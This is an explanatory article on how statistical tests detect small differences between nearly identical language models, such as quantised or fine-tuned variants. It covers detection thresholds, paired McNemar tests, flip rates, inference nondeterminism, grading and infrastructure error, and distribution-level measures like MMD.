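# How finite behavioural evaluations tell nearly identical AI models apart

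## What does it mean for a test to tell two models apart?

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text. Training sets its weights, which are billions of stored numbers. The program uses these weights and a given text (the prompt) to compute a probability for every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. It draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers run evaluations to find out what a model can do, by giving it a set of questions and grading its answers. A benchmark is an evaluation whose questions stay fixed, so that different models can answer the same ones.

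Many evaluations compare two nearly identical models. A developer may store a model's weights at lower precision (quantisation), which makes it cheaper to run and slightly changes its behaviour, or may train it a little further on new data (fine-tuning). The developer then needs to check whether the altered model still behaves like the original, but an evaluation with finitely many questions can detect only differences above a certain size.

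Developers who compress models already make claims of this kind. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) observes that they often release such models with a phrase like "negligible degradation", based on a difference of a fraction of a point in benchmark accuracy. Users have a different worry, because they reach many models through an API, an interface to models that run on the provider's own machines. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) points out that the provider may quantise or fine-tune a model without telling them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) notes that regulators assess a model once and then assume that the API will go on serving it.

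Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, a developer who signs the code need not publish a summary of its safety report for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with another. According to an encyclopaedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, similar safety can also exempt a model from independent external evaluation, and is judged partly by comparable benchmark performance.

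### A model as a source of random answers

Because the program draws its tokens at random, the same prompt can produce different answers. A model's output distribution for a prompt gives the probability of each possible answer. An evaluator who sees only the text sees a limited number of draws from this distribution, not the probabilities themselves.

A setting called temperature controls how much randomness enters the draw. At temperature zero the program always takes the most probable token, but on ordinary servers the same prompt can still produce different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) gave one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The texts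 differed because servers process requests from many users in batches. The size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers, and a different order gives a slightly different sum. When the experiment was repeated with routines that keep the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical. A model queried on a shared server therefore usually has an output distribution even at temperature zero.

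An evaluation reduces a model's answers to a single score. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the score on each question as the average the model would get over many attempts at that question, plus a random deviation. He also treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool that the evaluator could have used. The published score is therefore an estimate of the model's expected score, and running the same model on new questions would probably give a different result.

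A model's score also depends on how its answers are graded. In a small exploratory check on a single model, Singh changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from the model's text, and accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%, even though the text itself was identical. Comparing two models by score makes sense only when both are graded the same way.

### Four claims behind "the same model"

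Saying that two models are the same can mean, from the strongest claim to the weakest, that they have the same weights, the same output distribution on every prompt, the same expected score on some task, or scores that differ by less than a margin, an amount declared unimportant before testing.

As a toy example, suppose the task is a single question, "What is the capital of Australia?", and a model consists of three stored numbers, one for each answer it can give. The model gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's number divided by the sum of all three.

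| Model | Stored numbers | Canberra (correct) | Sydney | Melbourne | Strongest claim that holds against A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 3, 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | |
| B | 12, 6, 2 | 60% | 30% | 10% | same output distribution |
| C | 6, 1, 3 | 60% | 10% | 30% | same expected score |
| D | 59, 31, 10 | 59% | 31% | 10% | within a margin of 2 points |

B has different weights from A, but no number of answers could reveal the difference. C is right exactly as often as A but makes different mistakes. D is right slightly less often than A, though someone who has declared a two-point difference unimportant may still treat them as equivalent. The claims are ordered by logical strength, not by how closely the models' answers match. D answers much more like A than C does, even though C, not D, has the same expected score as A.

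Equal weights guarantee equal output distributions only if everything around the weights is also equal. Chauvin and colleagues count a change of hardware, serving software or system prompt (standing instructions that a provider places before the user's text) as a change to what the API serves. They adopt Gao and colleagues' standard for equivalence, which requires the same distribution of responses on every prompt. A benchmark score does not measure this. Gao and colleagues note that a test based on whether answers pass an automatic check can miss a difference between two distributions, as in the case of A and C.

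### False alarms, power and the detection threshold

Suppose one coin lands heads 50% of the time and another 52%. Someone who does not know these rates tosses each coin the same number of times and compares the shares of heads. Each coin stands for a model, each toss for a question and heads for a correct answer.

The test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that the two coins have the same bias. Even if this is true, the shares of heads will seldom match exactly, so the tester needs a rule for how large a gap counts as a difference. Any such rule will sometimes report a difference between two identical coins. The probability of this is the false-alarm rate, which testers commonly set at 5%. With 1,000 tosses of each coin, that means ignoring gaps below about 4.4 percentage points, because two identical fair coins produce a gap at least that large about 5% of the time.

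Power is the probability that the test reports a difference when one of a given size exists. For a coin at 50% and a coin at 52%, the test with 1,000 tosses each has a power of only about 15%. The tester will usually walk away having found nothing, although the coins do differ. The detection threshold is the smallest true difference that the test finds with a stated probability, here 80%, at a stated false-alarm rate, here 5%. Miller calls it the minimum detectable effect. A standard approximation gives these values for the coins:

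| Tosses of each coin | Gap that counts as a difference | Power for 50% against 52% | Detection threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 points | 6% | 20 points |
| 1,000 | 4.4 points | 15% | 6.3 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 81% | 2.0 points |

With 100 tosses, the test indicates a difference between these two coins only slightly more often than it would for two identical coins. Multiplying the number of tosses by 100 lowers the threshold only tenfold. (Real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, which changes the arithmetic; the discussion of benchmark scores gives the formulas.) The test sometimes detects differences below the threshold, and it misses a difference at the threshold one time in five.

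The detection threshold depends on the test and its sample size. In the table, it falls from 20 points to 2 even though the coins are the same in every row. A claim that two models differ by less than the detection threshold is incomplete unless it specifies the test and sample size, because another test of the same two models may have a far lower threshold.

Chauvin and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. They took five openly available models and removed a fraction of the weights from each, from about one in a thousand up to all of them. Then they tried three tests on the damaged copies:

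- A comparison of the texts that the models wrote in response to 25 prompts became reliable only when half of the weights were gone.
- Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions was enough once one weight in sixteen was missing.
- A comparison of logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to tokens, already worked at about one weight in a thousand, the smallest damage they tried. The prompt was the single letter "x".

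They used "reliable" to mean that comparing the original with the damaged copy gave a larger test result than comparing the original with itself about nine times in ten. This criterion differs somewhat from the 80% and 5% above, but the contrast between the tests does not depend on which is used. A copy that had lost one weight in a hundred would be below the threshold of the first two tests and well above that of the third.

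### Comparing question by question

When two models answer the same questions, an evaluator can compare their results question by question instead of comparing only their averages. This paired comparison removes some of the noise. If a test happens to contain many hard questions, both models score lower, and the effect largely cancels in the difference. Miller shows that pairing helps whenever the two models tend to get the same questions right and the same ones wrong, as nearly identical models can be expected to do.

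Pairing also shows how often two models differ on individual questions, which their average scores don't show. The flip rate is the share of questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong; some papers call it churn or discordance. Singh compared two quantised versions of one model, produced by different methods, on 1,000 school mathematics problems, and repeated the comparison five times with different data for the quantisation. The average scores were 74.28% and 73.70%, a gap of 0.58 points. Only the higher-scoring version was right on 9.12% of the problems, and only the lower-scoring version was right on 8.54%, so the flip rate was 17.66%, about thirty times the gap in scores. Singh chose this case because it is easy to read, and he notes that it is also the most extreme of the eight he tested. The pattern is still common. Among published results, he found 145 comparisons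 in which a compressed model scored exactly the same as its original, and in 128 of them the two models got different questions right.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta et al., 2024) introduced this measure and found that quantised models stayed within two points of the original's accuracy while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Dutta and colleagues thought it odd that flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right so nearly cancelled out. On a question with four options, a right answer that changes must become wrong, but a wrong answer that changes has only a one-in-three chance of becoming right if each of the other options is equally likely. Under that assumption, about three times as many wrong answers as right ones would have to change for the flips to balance.

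A flip can occur even when there is no difference between the models. If model A answers the Australian question twice, independently, the two answers will differ in correctness 48% of the time (a right answer followed by a wrong one, or the reverse, each with probability 0.6 × 0.4). When answers are random, a flip rate between two models therefore means little without the flip rate between two runs of the same model.

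### The best possible guess from one output

Flips count only changes between right and wrong answers. The total variation distance compares the whole output distributions. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives the standard definition, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, where an event is any set of one or more answers. This equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all answers. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Between A and C it is (0 + 0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2, and between A and D it is 0.01.

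This distance has a concrete meaning for testing. Suppose a judge sees one output, knows both distributions, and knows that either model is equally likely to have produced it. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, show that the best strategy is to name the model that gives this output the higher probability. Each possible output then adds half of the higher of its two probabilities to the judge's chance of being right. Summed over all outputs, this comes to

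(1 + distance) / 2.

For A and C, the higher probabilities are 0.6 for Canberra, 0.3 for Sydney and 0.3 for Melbourne. Half of their sum is 0.6, so the best possible judge correctly identifies which model produced a single output 60% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. For A and D, the figure is 50.5%.

Many do worse because they see less. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that a judge who works from a summary of the output can do no better than one who works from the output itself. A benchmark score is such a summary. A and C are both correct 60% of the time, so if a judge sees only whether each answer is right or wrong, the distance between them is zero and the best guess is a coin toss. A million more questions of the same kind would not help, but counting how often each model answers "Sydney" would tell them apart within a few dozen or a few hundred answers.

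## How small a difference can a benchmark score reveal?

The smallest difference between two models that a benchmark can detect depends on how much the gap in their scores would vary if an evaluator repeated the comparison with new questions.

### From the spread of a score to a detection threshold

Suppose a model would correctly answer a share p of a large pool of questions, and an evaluator tests it on N questions drawn at random from that pool. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the variance of a single result (its average squared distance from the mean) is p(1 − p). The variance of the average over N questions is p(1 − p)/N, and its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the score and the model's accuracy on the whole pool. With p = 50% and N = 1,000, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points.

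If a second model with the same accuracy p answers N different questions, the chance errors in the two scores are unrelated. Their variances therefore add, so the difference between the scores has a variance of 2p(1 − p)/N. With 1,000 questions per model, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points.

With this many questions, the measured difference follows a normal distribution around the true difference. Two equally accurate models produce a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors, in either direction, 5% of the time. A tester who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate therefore ignores any smaller gap. A true difference of 1.96 standard errors would be detected only half the time, because the measured gap is as likely to fall below the cut-off as above it. To be detected 80% of the time, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger. The detection threshold is therefore 2.80 standard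 errors, or 6.3 points, as for the two coins.

A developer who has compressed a model usually wants to know only whether it got worse. A one-sided test puts the whole 5% on that side. This lowers the cut-off to 1.645 standard errors and the threshold to 2.49 standard errors, or 5.6 points. The calculations below are one-sided unless marked otherwise.

### Why pairing lowers the threshold

On a real benchmark both models answer the same questions. Give each question a value of +1 if only the original model gets it right, −1 if only the altered model does, and 0 if they are both right or both wrong. The average of these values is the drop in accuracy. Their variance is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. The squares are 1 for every flipped question and 0 for every other, so their average is the flip rate, f. If the two models are equally accurate, the average value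 is zero and nothing needs subtracting. The variance of the measured drop over N questions is then simply

f / N.

Accuracy no longer appears in the formula. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) takes an accuracy of 50% and a flip rate of 10% as typical of a compressed model and its original. For those values, the variance is 0.5/N without pairing and 0.1/N with it, so pairing divides the standard error by about 2.2. With 1,000 questions, the detection threshold falls from 5.6 to 2.5 points.

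Pairing saves more questions on some benchmarks than on others. In 1,707 published comparisons of compressed models with their originals, Singh found a median flip rate of 12%. At that rate, pairing cuts the number of questions needed to about a quarter. The typical flip rate was 14% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but only 4.8% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. An evaluator therefore needs nearly three times as many questions from MMLU to reach the same threshold, even though MMLU is easier.

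For a true drop δ, the drop measured in standard errors is δ·√(N/f), and the power of the test is

1 − Φ(1.645 − δ·√(N/f)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. A power of 80% requires the drop to be 2.49 standard errors, so the number of questions must be

N = f·(2.49/δ)².

With a flip rate of 10%, this gives about 6,200 questions for a true drop of one point and about 69,000 for a drop of 0.3 points.

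| Flip rate | Questions for a drop of 2 points | 1 point | 0.3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 620 | 2,500 | 27,000 |
| 10% | 1,500 | 6,200 | 69,000 |
| 20% | 3,100 | 12,400 | 137,000 |

Halving the drop quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it. The same drop is harder to detect when the flip rate is higher, because most of the extra flips cancel out and add only noise.

### McNemar's test

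The formula helps an evaluator plan a comparison. To analyse the results, evaluators usually use a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It sets aside questions on which the models agree, since these don't help to decide which model is better. If the two models are equally accurate, a flipped question is as likely to be a loss (the original was right and the altered model is wrong) as a gain. The p-value is therefore the probability that a fair coin, tossed once for each flip, would give at least as many heads as there were losses. The evaluator reports a drop if the p-value is below 5%.

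Suppose ten questions change between right and wrong from one model to the other. A fair coin tossed ten times gives eight or more heads 5.5% of the time, so eight losses and two gains just miss the 5% threshold for reporting a drop. Nine losses and one gain are enough, because nine or more heads come up only 1.1% of the time.

McNemar approximated this probability with a formula and tested for differences in both directions. Kübler and colleagues compute it exactly and test only for losses, which halves the p-value when the altered model scores lower. In one of their comparisons, 2,283 of 25,282 questions flipped, with 1,241 losses and 1,042 gains. Equally accurate models would produce an excess of losses at least this large about twice in 100,000 comparisons. A different quantised version of the same model had 2,201 flips, but these were 1,095 losses and 1,106 gains, which is no evidence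 of a drop in accuracy. A rule based only on the flip rate would have treated the two versions alike.

### How many published comparisons had enough questions?

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, found that researchers who build language models had largely ignored statistical power. To estimate power, they assumed a true difference and a rate of agreement between two models, simulated thousands of sets of results, ran McNemar's test on each, and counted how often the test detected a difference.

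They applied this to GLUE, then a popular collection of language-understanding tasks. On one task with 1,725 test items, the detection threshold was about 1.6 points, while the improvements reported by papers claiming a new best result averaged 0.6 points. On the smallest task, with 147 items, the threshold was 5.3 points and the average claimed improvement was 1.7. The threshold was below the average claimed improvement on every test set with 3,000 items or more. On the largest, with 390,965 items, it was 0.11 points. They estimated that only 46% of the past improvements they examined came from comparisons with adequate power.

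Low power also distorts the differences that a test detects. If a gap must be at least three points to count as significant, a true difference of one point can reach significance only when chance at least triples it. Card and colleagues therefore warn that significant results from small test sets tend to exaggerate the true difference and sometimes get its direction wrong.

Miller (2024) applied power analysis to the evaluation of large language models. Under assumptions he calls fictional but reasonable, a two-sided paired comparison needs 969 questions to detect a difference of three points, and he suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000. Many benchmarks are still less sensitive than that. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) published detection thresholds, averaged over all pairs of nine models, for the 35 benchmarks in MedHELM, a suite of medical tasks. The thresholds range from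 0.7 to 9.2 points, and 23 of the 35 are three points or more. The nine models came from several companies. Nearly identical models would differ less often in which questions they answer correctly, so their thresholds would be lower.

All these formulas assume that the questions are independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of related questions. DROP, a test of reading comprehension, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage is likely to get several of its questions wrong, so each further question on that passage adds less information than a question on a new passage. When Miller allowed for this with real results, the standard error of a model's score on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, making the score only about as precise as one from 1,000 independent questions. For a benchmark that poses each mathematics problem in several languages, the error nearly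 doubled. In a paired comparison, the correction depends on whether the flips occur in clusters, which the evaluator has to check separately.

### Can a test detect a drop of 0.3 points?

Kübler and colleagues at Amazon ran the most detailed trial of McNemar's test on compressed models. They compared 17 variants of four open models with the originals, using six benchmarks with 25,282 questions. They began with four changes that in theory should not affect a model's answers. Using Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, they repeated the same run, switched to different serving software, used one processor instead of eight, and used an older type of processor. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the questions flipped. The simple repeat produced 331 flips, 328 of them on the mathematics benchmark, where answers are long. The test detected no drop in any of the four cases.

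A variant may lose accuracy on every benchmark or on just one, so Kübler and colleagues combine the six sets of results in three ways:

- The pooled test treats all the questions as one large benchmark. It is the most powerful if the damage is spread evenly, but a loss on a small benchmark can disappear among thousands of unaffected questions.
- The max-drop test takes the benchmark with the largest drop in standard errors and asks how often chance alone would produce one as large somewhere among the six.
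- Fisher's method computes a p-value for each benchmark and combines the six into one. In simulations, its power lay between that of the other two.

They count a variant as degraded if any of the three p-values is below 5%. By that rule, eight of the 13 variants whose answers could have changed were degraded. One of them, a 4-bit version of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3, lost 39 points, which they attribute to a bug in the serving software. The table lists some of the others. Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing text, and the cache holds those it will need again for later tokens.

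| Model | What the variant stores or computes at lower precision | Drop in points | Flip rate | Pooled p | Max-drop p | Fisher p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | weights, 4-bit | 1.73 | 12.6% | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Llama 8B | weights, 8-bit | 0.11 | 4.5% | 0.21 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| Llama 8B | weights and activations, 8-bit integers | 0.02 | 7.5% | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Llama 8B | cache and attention, 8-bit | 0.79 | 9.0% | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
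| Llama 70B | weights and activations, 8-bit integers | 0.61 | 4.2% | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Llama 70B | cache and attention, 8-bit | 0.29 | 4.2% | 0.025 | 0.046 | 0.076 |
| Mistral Small | weights, 4-bit | 0.87 | 10.6% | <0.001 | 0.008 | <0.001 |

From the 0.29-point drop in the 70B model, Kübler and colleagues conclude that their tests are sensitive enough to confidently attribute drops of as little as 0.3 points to real degradation. But 0.29 points is only the smallest measured drop that the pooled test reported, and the detection threshold of this comparison is higher, at about 0.36 points. The 70B model answered only 20,282 questions, because a mismatch in how the software read its answers had made the mathematics benchmark unusable. With a flip rate of 4.18%, the standard error is 0.144 points, and the pooled test reports any measured drop above about 0.24. If the true drop were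 0.29 points, the measured drop would exceed that cut-off in only about 65% of repetitions, which is the test's power.

The rule also produces more false alarms than a single test. Three tests with a false-alarm rate of 5% each can have a combined rate of up to 15%. Kübler and colleagues acknowledge this, but found in simulations that the rate stays below this limit, since the three tests use the same data and often give the same result. A tester who wants to keep the combined rate to at most 5% can require at least one of the three p-values to be below 1.67%. The 0.29-point drop then no longer counts as a degradation, because its smallest p-value is 2.5%.

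The 8-bit version of the 8B model's weights would still count, although its total drop was only 0.11 points. Across all the benchmarks it had 577 losses and 549 gains, an unremarkable split, and the pooled test does not detect a difference. The other two tests detect one mainly because of GPQA, where the variant had 17 losses and only four gains. A developer who cares about average accuracy would accept this variant, but one who worries about damage to a single skill would reject it. Neither p-value is corrected for the 13 such variants in the experiment, and testing that many makes a lopsided result more likely to appear by chance. More GPQA-type questions would settle the matter better than choosing between pooling methods.

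### Leaving out questions that never flip

Since McNemar's test uses only the questions on which two models disagree, an evaluator could save money by not asking the others. Suppose that 10% of 10,000 questions flip and the drop is one point. If the evaluator could somehow keep only the 1,000 that flip, the flip rate would rise to 100% and the drop to ten points. Measured in standard errors, the drop, δ·√(N/f), would be 3.2 either way, so the power would not change.

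No one knows in advance exactly which questions will flip, so Kübler and colleagues guessed. They ran the original 8B model ten times, with some randomness, on the 12,032 questions of the MMLU-Pro benchmark, then removed the questions it always got right or always got wrong. The remaining 6,807 questions included 2,116 of the 2,472 flips for the 4-bit variant and 1,662 of the 1,864 for the variant with the 8-bit cache.

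Assuming the lost flips were split between losses and gains in the same proportion as the rest, the detection threshold rises by only 6 to 8%. Removing the same number of questions at random would raise it by about a third. But the lost flips occurred on questions for which the original model's answers had never varied, so damage that mainly affects such questions would be harder to detect on the reduced benchmark. The reduced benchmark also no longer measures a model's overall accuracy.

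### Why a model disagrees with itself

The simple repeat in Kübler and colleagues' experiment flipped 331 answers even at temperature zero. As with the 1,000 texts about Feynman, the cause is that rounded sums depend on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Real processors keep more digits, but they perform billions of additions, and the order depends on the batch size, the software, and the type and number of processors.

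These errors usually change nothing, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny error can change which one ranks higher. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so the rest of the text can then change too. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du and Khan (2026) gave models the same prompts on the same hardware at temperature zero and changed only the 16-bit number format. Between 49% and 100% of the outputs differed, depending on the model and the benchmark.

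Such a split is more likely in long answers. Yuan, Li and colleagues tested models at temperature zero in 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size (*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). For a model with 7 billion weights that reasons at length before it answers, accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, had a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points across the 12 settings. A score on 30 questions would vary about that much if a coin toss decided whether each answer was right. The variation almost vanished with 32-bit numbers, which keep more digits but take more memory and computing time.

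Agents vary even more, because the timing and output of their tools add randomness. An agent is a model that works on a task in many steps, running programs and reading the results. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build web applications, found that outcomes flipped between identical runs at temperature zero on 11.5% of 980 tasks for one model and 12.7% of 820 tasks for another. These rates are as high as the one Singh found between compressed models and their originals.

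Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repair tasks. They combined three models, two temperature settings and two scaffolds (the programs that connect a model to its tools). Scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst of ten identical runs. The runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on average. Given five attempts at each task, it would solve an estimated 52.9% at least once and 15.5% all five times.

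Many published results for agents come from a single run. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as some of these did, then a two-sided comparison of one run with another has a detection threshold of 5.9 points. Averaging over nine runs of each agent reduces the threshold to about two points, and averaging over 36 reduces it to about one. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports the same numbers from Bjarnason and colleagues' power analysis. These thresholds apply to differences on these 500 tasks; the agent that scores lower here might score higher on other tasks.

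### Asking the same question more than once

Repeated runs reduce only part of the noise, and Miller gives a formula that shows which part. Let each model answer each of n questions K times. The two-sided detection threshold is then

2.80·√((ω² + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/K)/n).

Here σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each model's answers to the same question vary at random, and ω² measures how much the gap between the models' success rates varies from question to question. When the models are equally accurate and K = 1, the three terms add up to the flip rate, so this formula agrees with the earlier one. Repeating each question reduces the effect of random variation in the answers but leaves ω² unchanged, because only new questions can show whether the chosen ones happened to favour one model.

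Miller's example has 198 questions, with ω² = 1/9 and σ_A² = σ_B² = 1/6. Sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the threshold from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Even unlimited sampling would only lower it to about 6.6.

A benchmark can detect smaller differences between nearly identical models. If two models have almost the same chance of success on every question, ω² is close to zero, and repeating questions works nearly as well as adding new ones. With ω² at zero and the other numbers unchanged, ten answers per question would give a threshold of 3.6 points.

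This advantage can disappear at temperature zero. Suppose one model has a 51% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly and the other has a 49% chance. At a temperature of one, their success rates differ by two percentage points. At temperature zero, each model always gives its more probable answer, so one is always right and the other always wrong. Repeating the question can't average out this fixed difference. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise for this reason, and because it may change the score. Such a change appears in Bjarnason and colleagues' results, where one agent solved 31.4% of the tasks at a temperature of one and 20.4% at zero, while the standard deviation between runs was 1.0 percentage points at both settings.

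### Errors that more questions do not remove

Adding questions or runs reduces random noise but not systematic error, which pushes every result in the same direction. Suppose the evaluation set-up lowers one model's score by two points and the other's by half a point. As the number of questions grows, the second model's measured lead approaches its true lead plus 1.5 points. With enough questions, McNemar's test will almost certainly show a difference even if the two models are equally accurate. The test would be working correctly, because the graded results do differ.

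The grading rule is one source of such errors. Changing the answer-extraction rule raised an unchanged model's score from 23.2% to 56.6%. Adding questions would not remove this 33-point difference, although it would reduce the standard error from about 1.5 points on 1,000 questions to 0.15 on 100,000. In the same exploratory study of one small model, Singh found that several changes to the evaluation settings flipped between 0.8 and 1.6 times as many answers as quantising the model did.

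Grading both models by the same rule removes much of the problem of grading errors, but not all of it. If fine-tuning teaches a model to write "The answer is twelve" where it used to write "12", a rule that accepts only digits will penalise only the new version. An evaluator can find such errors by reading a sample of the answers that were graded differently for the two models.

The computer an agent works on can have the same effect. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The company ran the same model on the same tasks under six limits on memory and processing power. The model scored six points higher with no limit than when the benchmark's specifications were strictly enforced. Raising the resources to about three times the specified amount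 mainly prevented crashes, and the score changed no more than chance would explain. Raising them further let the agent succeed with methods that had previously run out of memory, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

Anthropic recommends being sceptical of differences below three points on such leaderboards unless the set-ups are documented and matched, and notes that these effects add to the sampling error. Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the resource limits for version 4.0 so that they no longer affect the scores, but the random noise remains. Version 4.0 has 66 tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*. If the results on 12% of them flipped between two runs, as in the web-development study, a comparison based on one run of each model would have a detection threshold of about 11 points.

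## Can models with the same score still be told apart by their outputs?

Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right. After compression, it gets 60 of those 700 wrong but gets 60 of the other 300 right. The score is still 70%, but 120 answers have changed between right and wrong, so an evaluator can easily tell the two models apart by comparing their outputs.

### How much an average hides

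Singh measured this kind of cancellation in his collection of 1,707 published comparisons of models with 1.3 billion to 405 billion weights. The median flip rate was 12%, about five times the median score difference of 2.2 points.

About four fifths of these comparisons involve volunteers' compressed versions of models from 2023, and the rest come from one company's later releases. The later versions changed far fewer answers, with a median flip rate of 4.8% compared with 13.7% for the earlier ones. The median score difference was proportionally smaller too, at 0.9 points compared with 2.6, so the ratio of flip rate to score difference was 5.2 in both groups.

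The factor of five partly reflects how short many of the tests were. On 200 questions, two equally accurate models with a flip rate of 12% will typically differ by about 1.7 points through chance alone, which is a seventh of the flip rate. On 10,000 questions, the typical difference falls to 0.23 points, a fiftieth of the flip rate.

Answers flipped in 128 of the 145 comparisons with exactly equal scores, and in half of the 145 the flip rate was at least 7.2%. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, the compressed model lost 34 right answers and gained 34 others, so a third of the answers changed. Singh notes that equal scores are more likely to arise by chance on such a short test.

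Dutta and colleagues introduced the flip rate in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. They distinguish measures of capability, such as accuracy, from measures of distance, which show how far a model's behaviour has moved from that of the original model. Kübler and colleagues object that flips also often occur when nobody has altered the model, so a flip rate means little unless it is compared with the rate between two runs of the original.

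The flip rate also depends on the questions. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) explains this by the margin, which is the model's preference for its chosen answer over the runner-up. Compression shifts all the probabilities slightly, which changes the chosen answer only if the margin was close to zero. The same compressed model will therefore flip many answers on a benchmark with many near-ties, but few on one where the original model's margins were nearly always large.

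### When the better method depends on the calibration sample

Cancellation can be even more complete between two compressed versions of the same model. GPTQ and AWQ are methods of storing each of a model's weights in 4 bits. Both run a small set of texts, the calibration sample, through the model to decide how to round the weights. Singh compressed four models with each method and tested the compressed versions on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. He did this with five different calibration samples of 128 passages, using the same sample for both methods each time.

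In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the method that scored higher with one calibration sample scored lower with another. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the two methods' average scores differed by 1.7 points, while GPTQ's score varied by 4.0 points across calibration samples. A developer who compresses a model once with each method can easily choose the one that scores lower on average.

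The evidence is stronger for MMLU than for GSM8K. Three of the five reversals occurred on GSM8K, where Singh used only 1,000 questions and the scores varied between calibration samples by about 2 to 3.5 standard errors. On MMLU they varied by 5.5 to 17.5 standard errors. Averaging over all five calibration samples helped. In six of the eight combinations, the ranking of the averages stayed the same in more than 95% of Singh's resamples.

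Counting flips, the answers that change between right and wrong, still misses some changes. For the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, 28.7% of answers differed between the two versions, but only 17.7% were flips. In the other 11%, the two versions gave different wrong answers. An evaluator can detect these changes only by comparing the answers themselves.

### How the number of samples grows

The total variation distance determines how well a judge can guess which model produced a single answer. Evidence accumulates over many answers, so the judge can detect even a small distance, but the number of answers needed rises steeply as the distance shrinks.

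Suppose one model gives a certain answer 10% of the time and another gives it 11% of the time. If the evaluator records only whether this answer appears, the distance is 0.01. With n answers from each model, the difference between the two observed shares has a variance of (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.11 × 0.89)/n. A one-sided test with 80% power needs a true difference of 2.487 standard errors (rounded to 2.49 above), so

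n = 2.487² × (0.0900 + 0.0979)/0.01² ≈ 11,600 answers per model.

If the second model gives the answer 10.5% of the time, the evaluator needs about 45,500 answers per model. As with benchmark scores, halving the difference between the two models' rates roughly quadruples the number of answers needed.

The number of answers needed grows more slowly if one model gives an answer that the other never gives. If it gives that answer 1% of the time, the distance is again 0.01, but 161 answers are enough for an 80% chance of seeing it at least once. Quantisation and light fine-tuning mostly adjust the probabilities of answers that both models already give, so the number usually grows at the faster rate.

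Longer texts also make probabilities harder to estimate. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so the number of possible 50-token texts has 256 digits. A few hundred samples may not contain the same text twice, so the evaluator can't estimate each text's probability by counting.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Gao and colleagues get around this by measuring how similar the texts are. If two models have the same output distribution, a text from one is on average as similar to a text from the other as it is to another text from the same model. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far this fails to hold:

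1. Send the same prompts to both models and collect several texts for each prompt.
2. Measure the similarity of every pair of texts that answer the same prompt.
3. Average the similarity over pairs from the first model, over pairs from the second model, and over pairs with one text from each.
4. Add the two averages within models and subtract twice the average between models.

For the toy models that name the capital of Australia, let the similarity be 1 if two answers name the same city and 0 otherwise. Two answers from A match with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, and so do two answers from C. An answer from A matches one from C with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.42. The MMD between A and C is therefore 0.46 + 0.46 − 2 × 0.42 = 0.08, while the MMD between A and D is only 0.0002.

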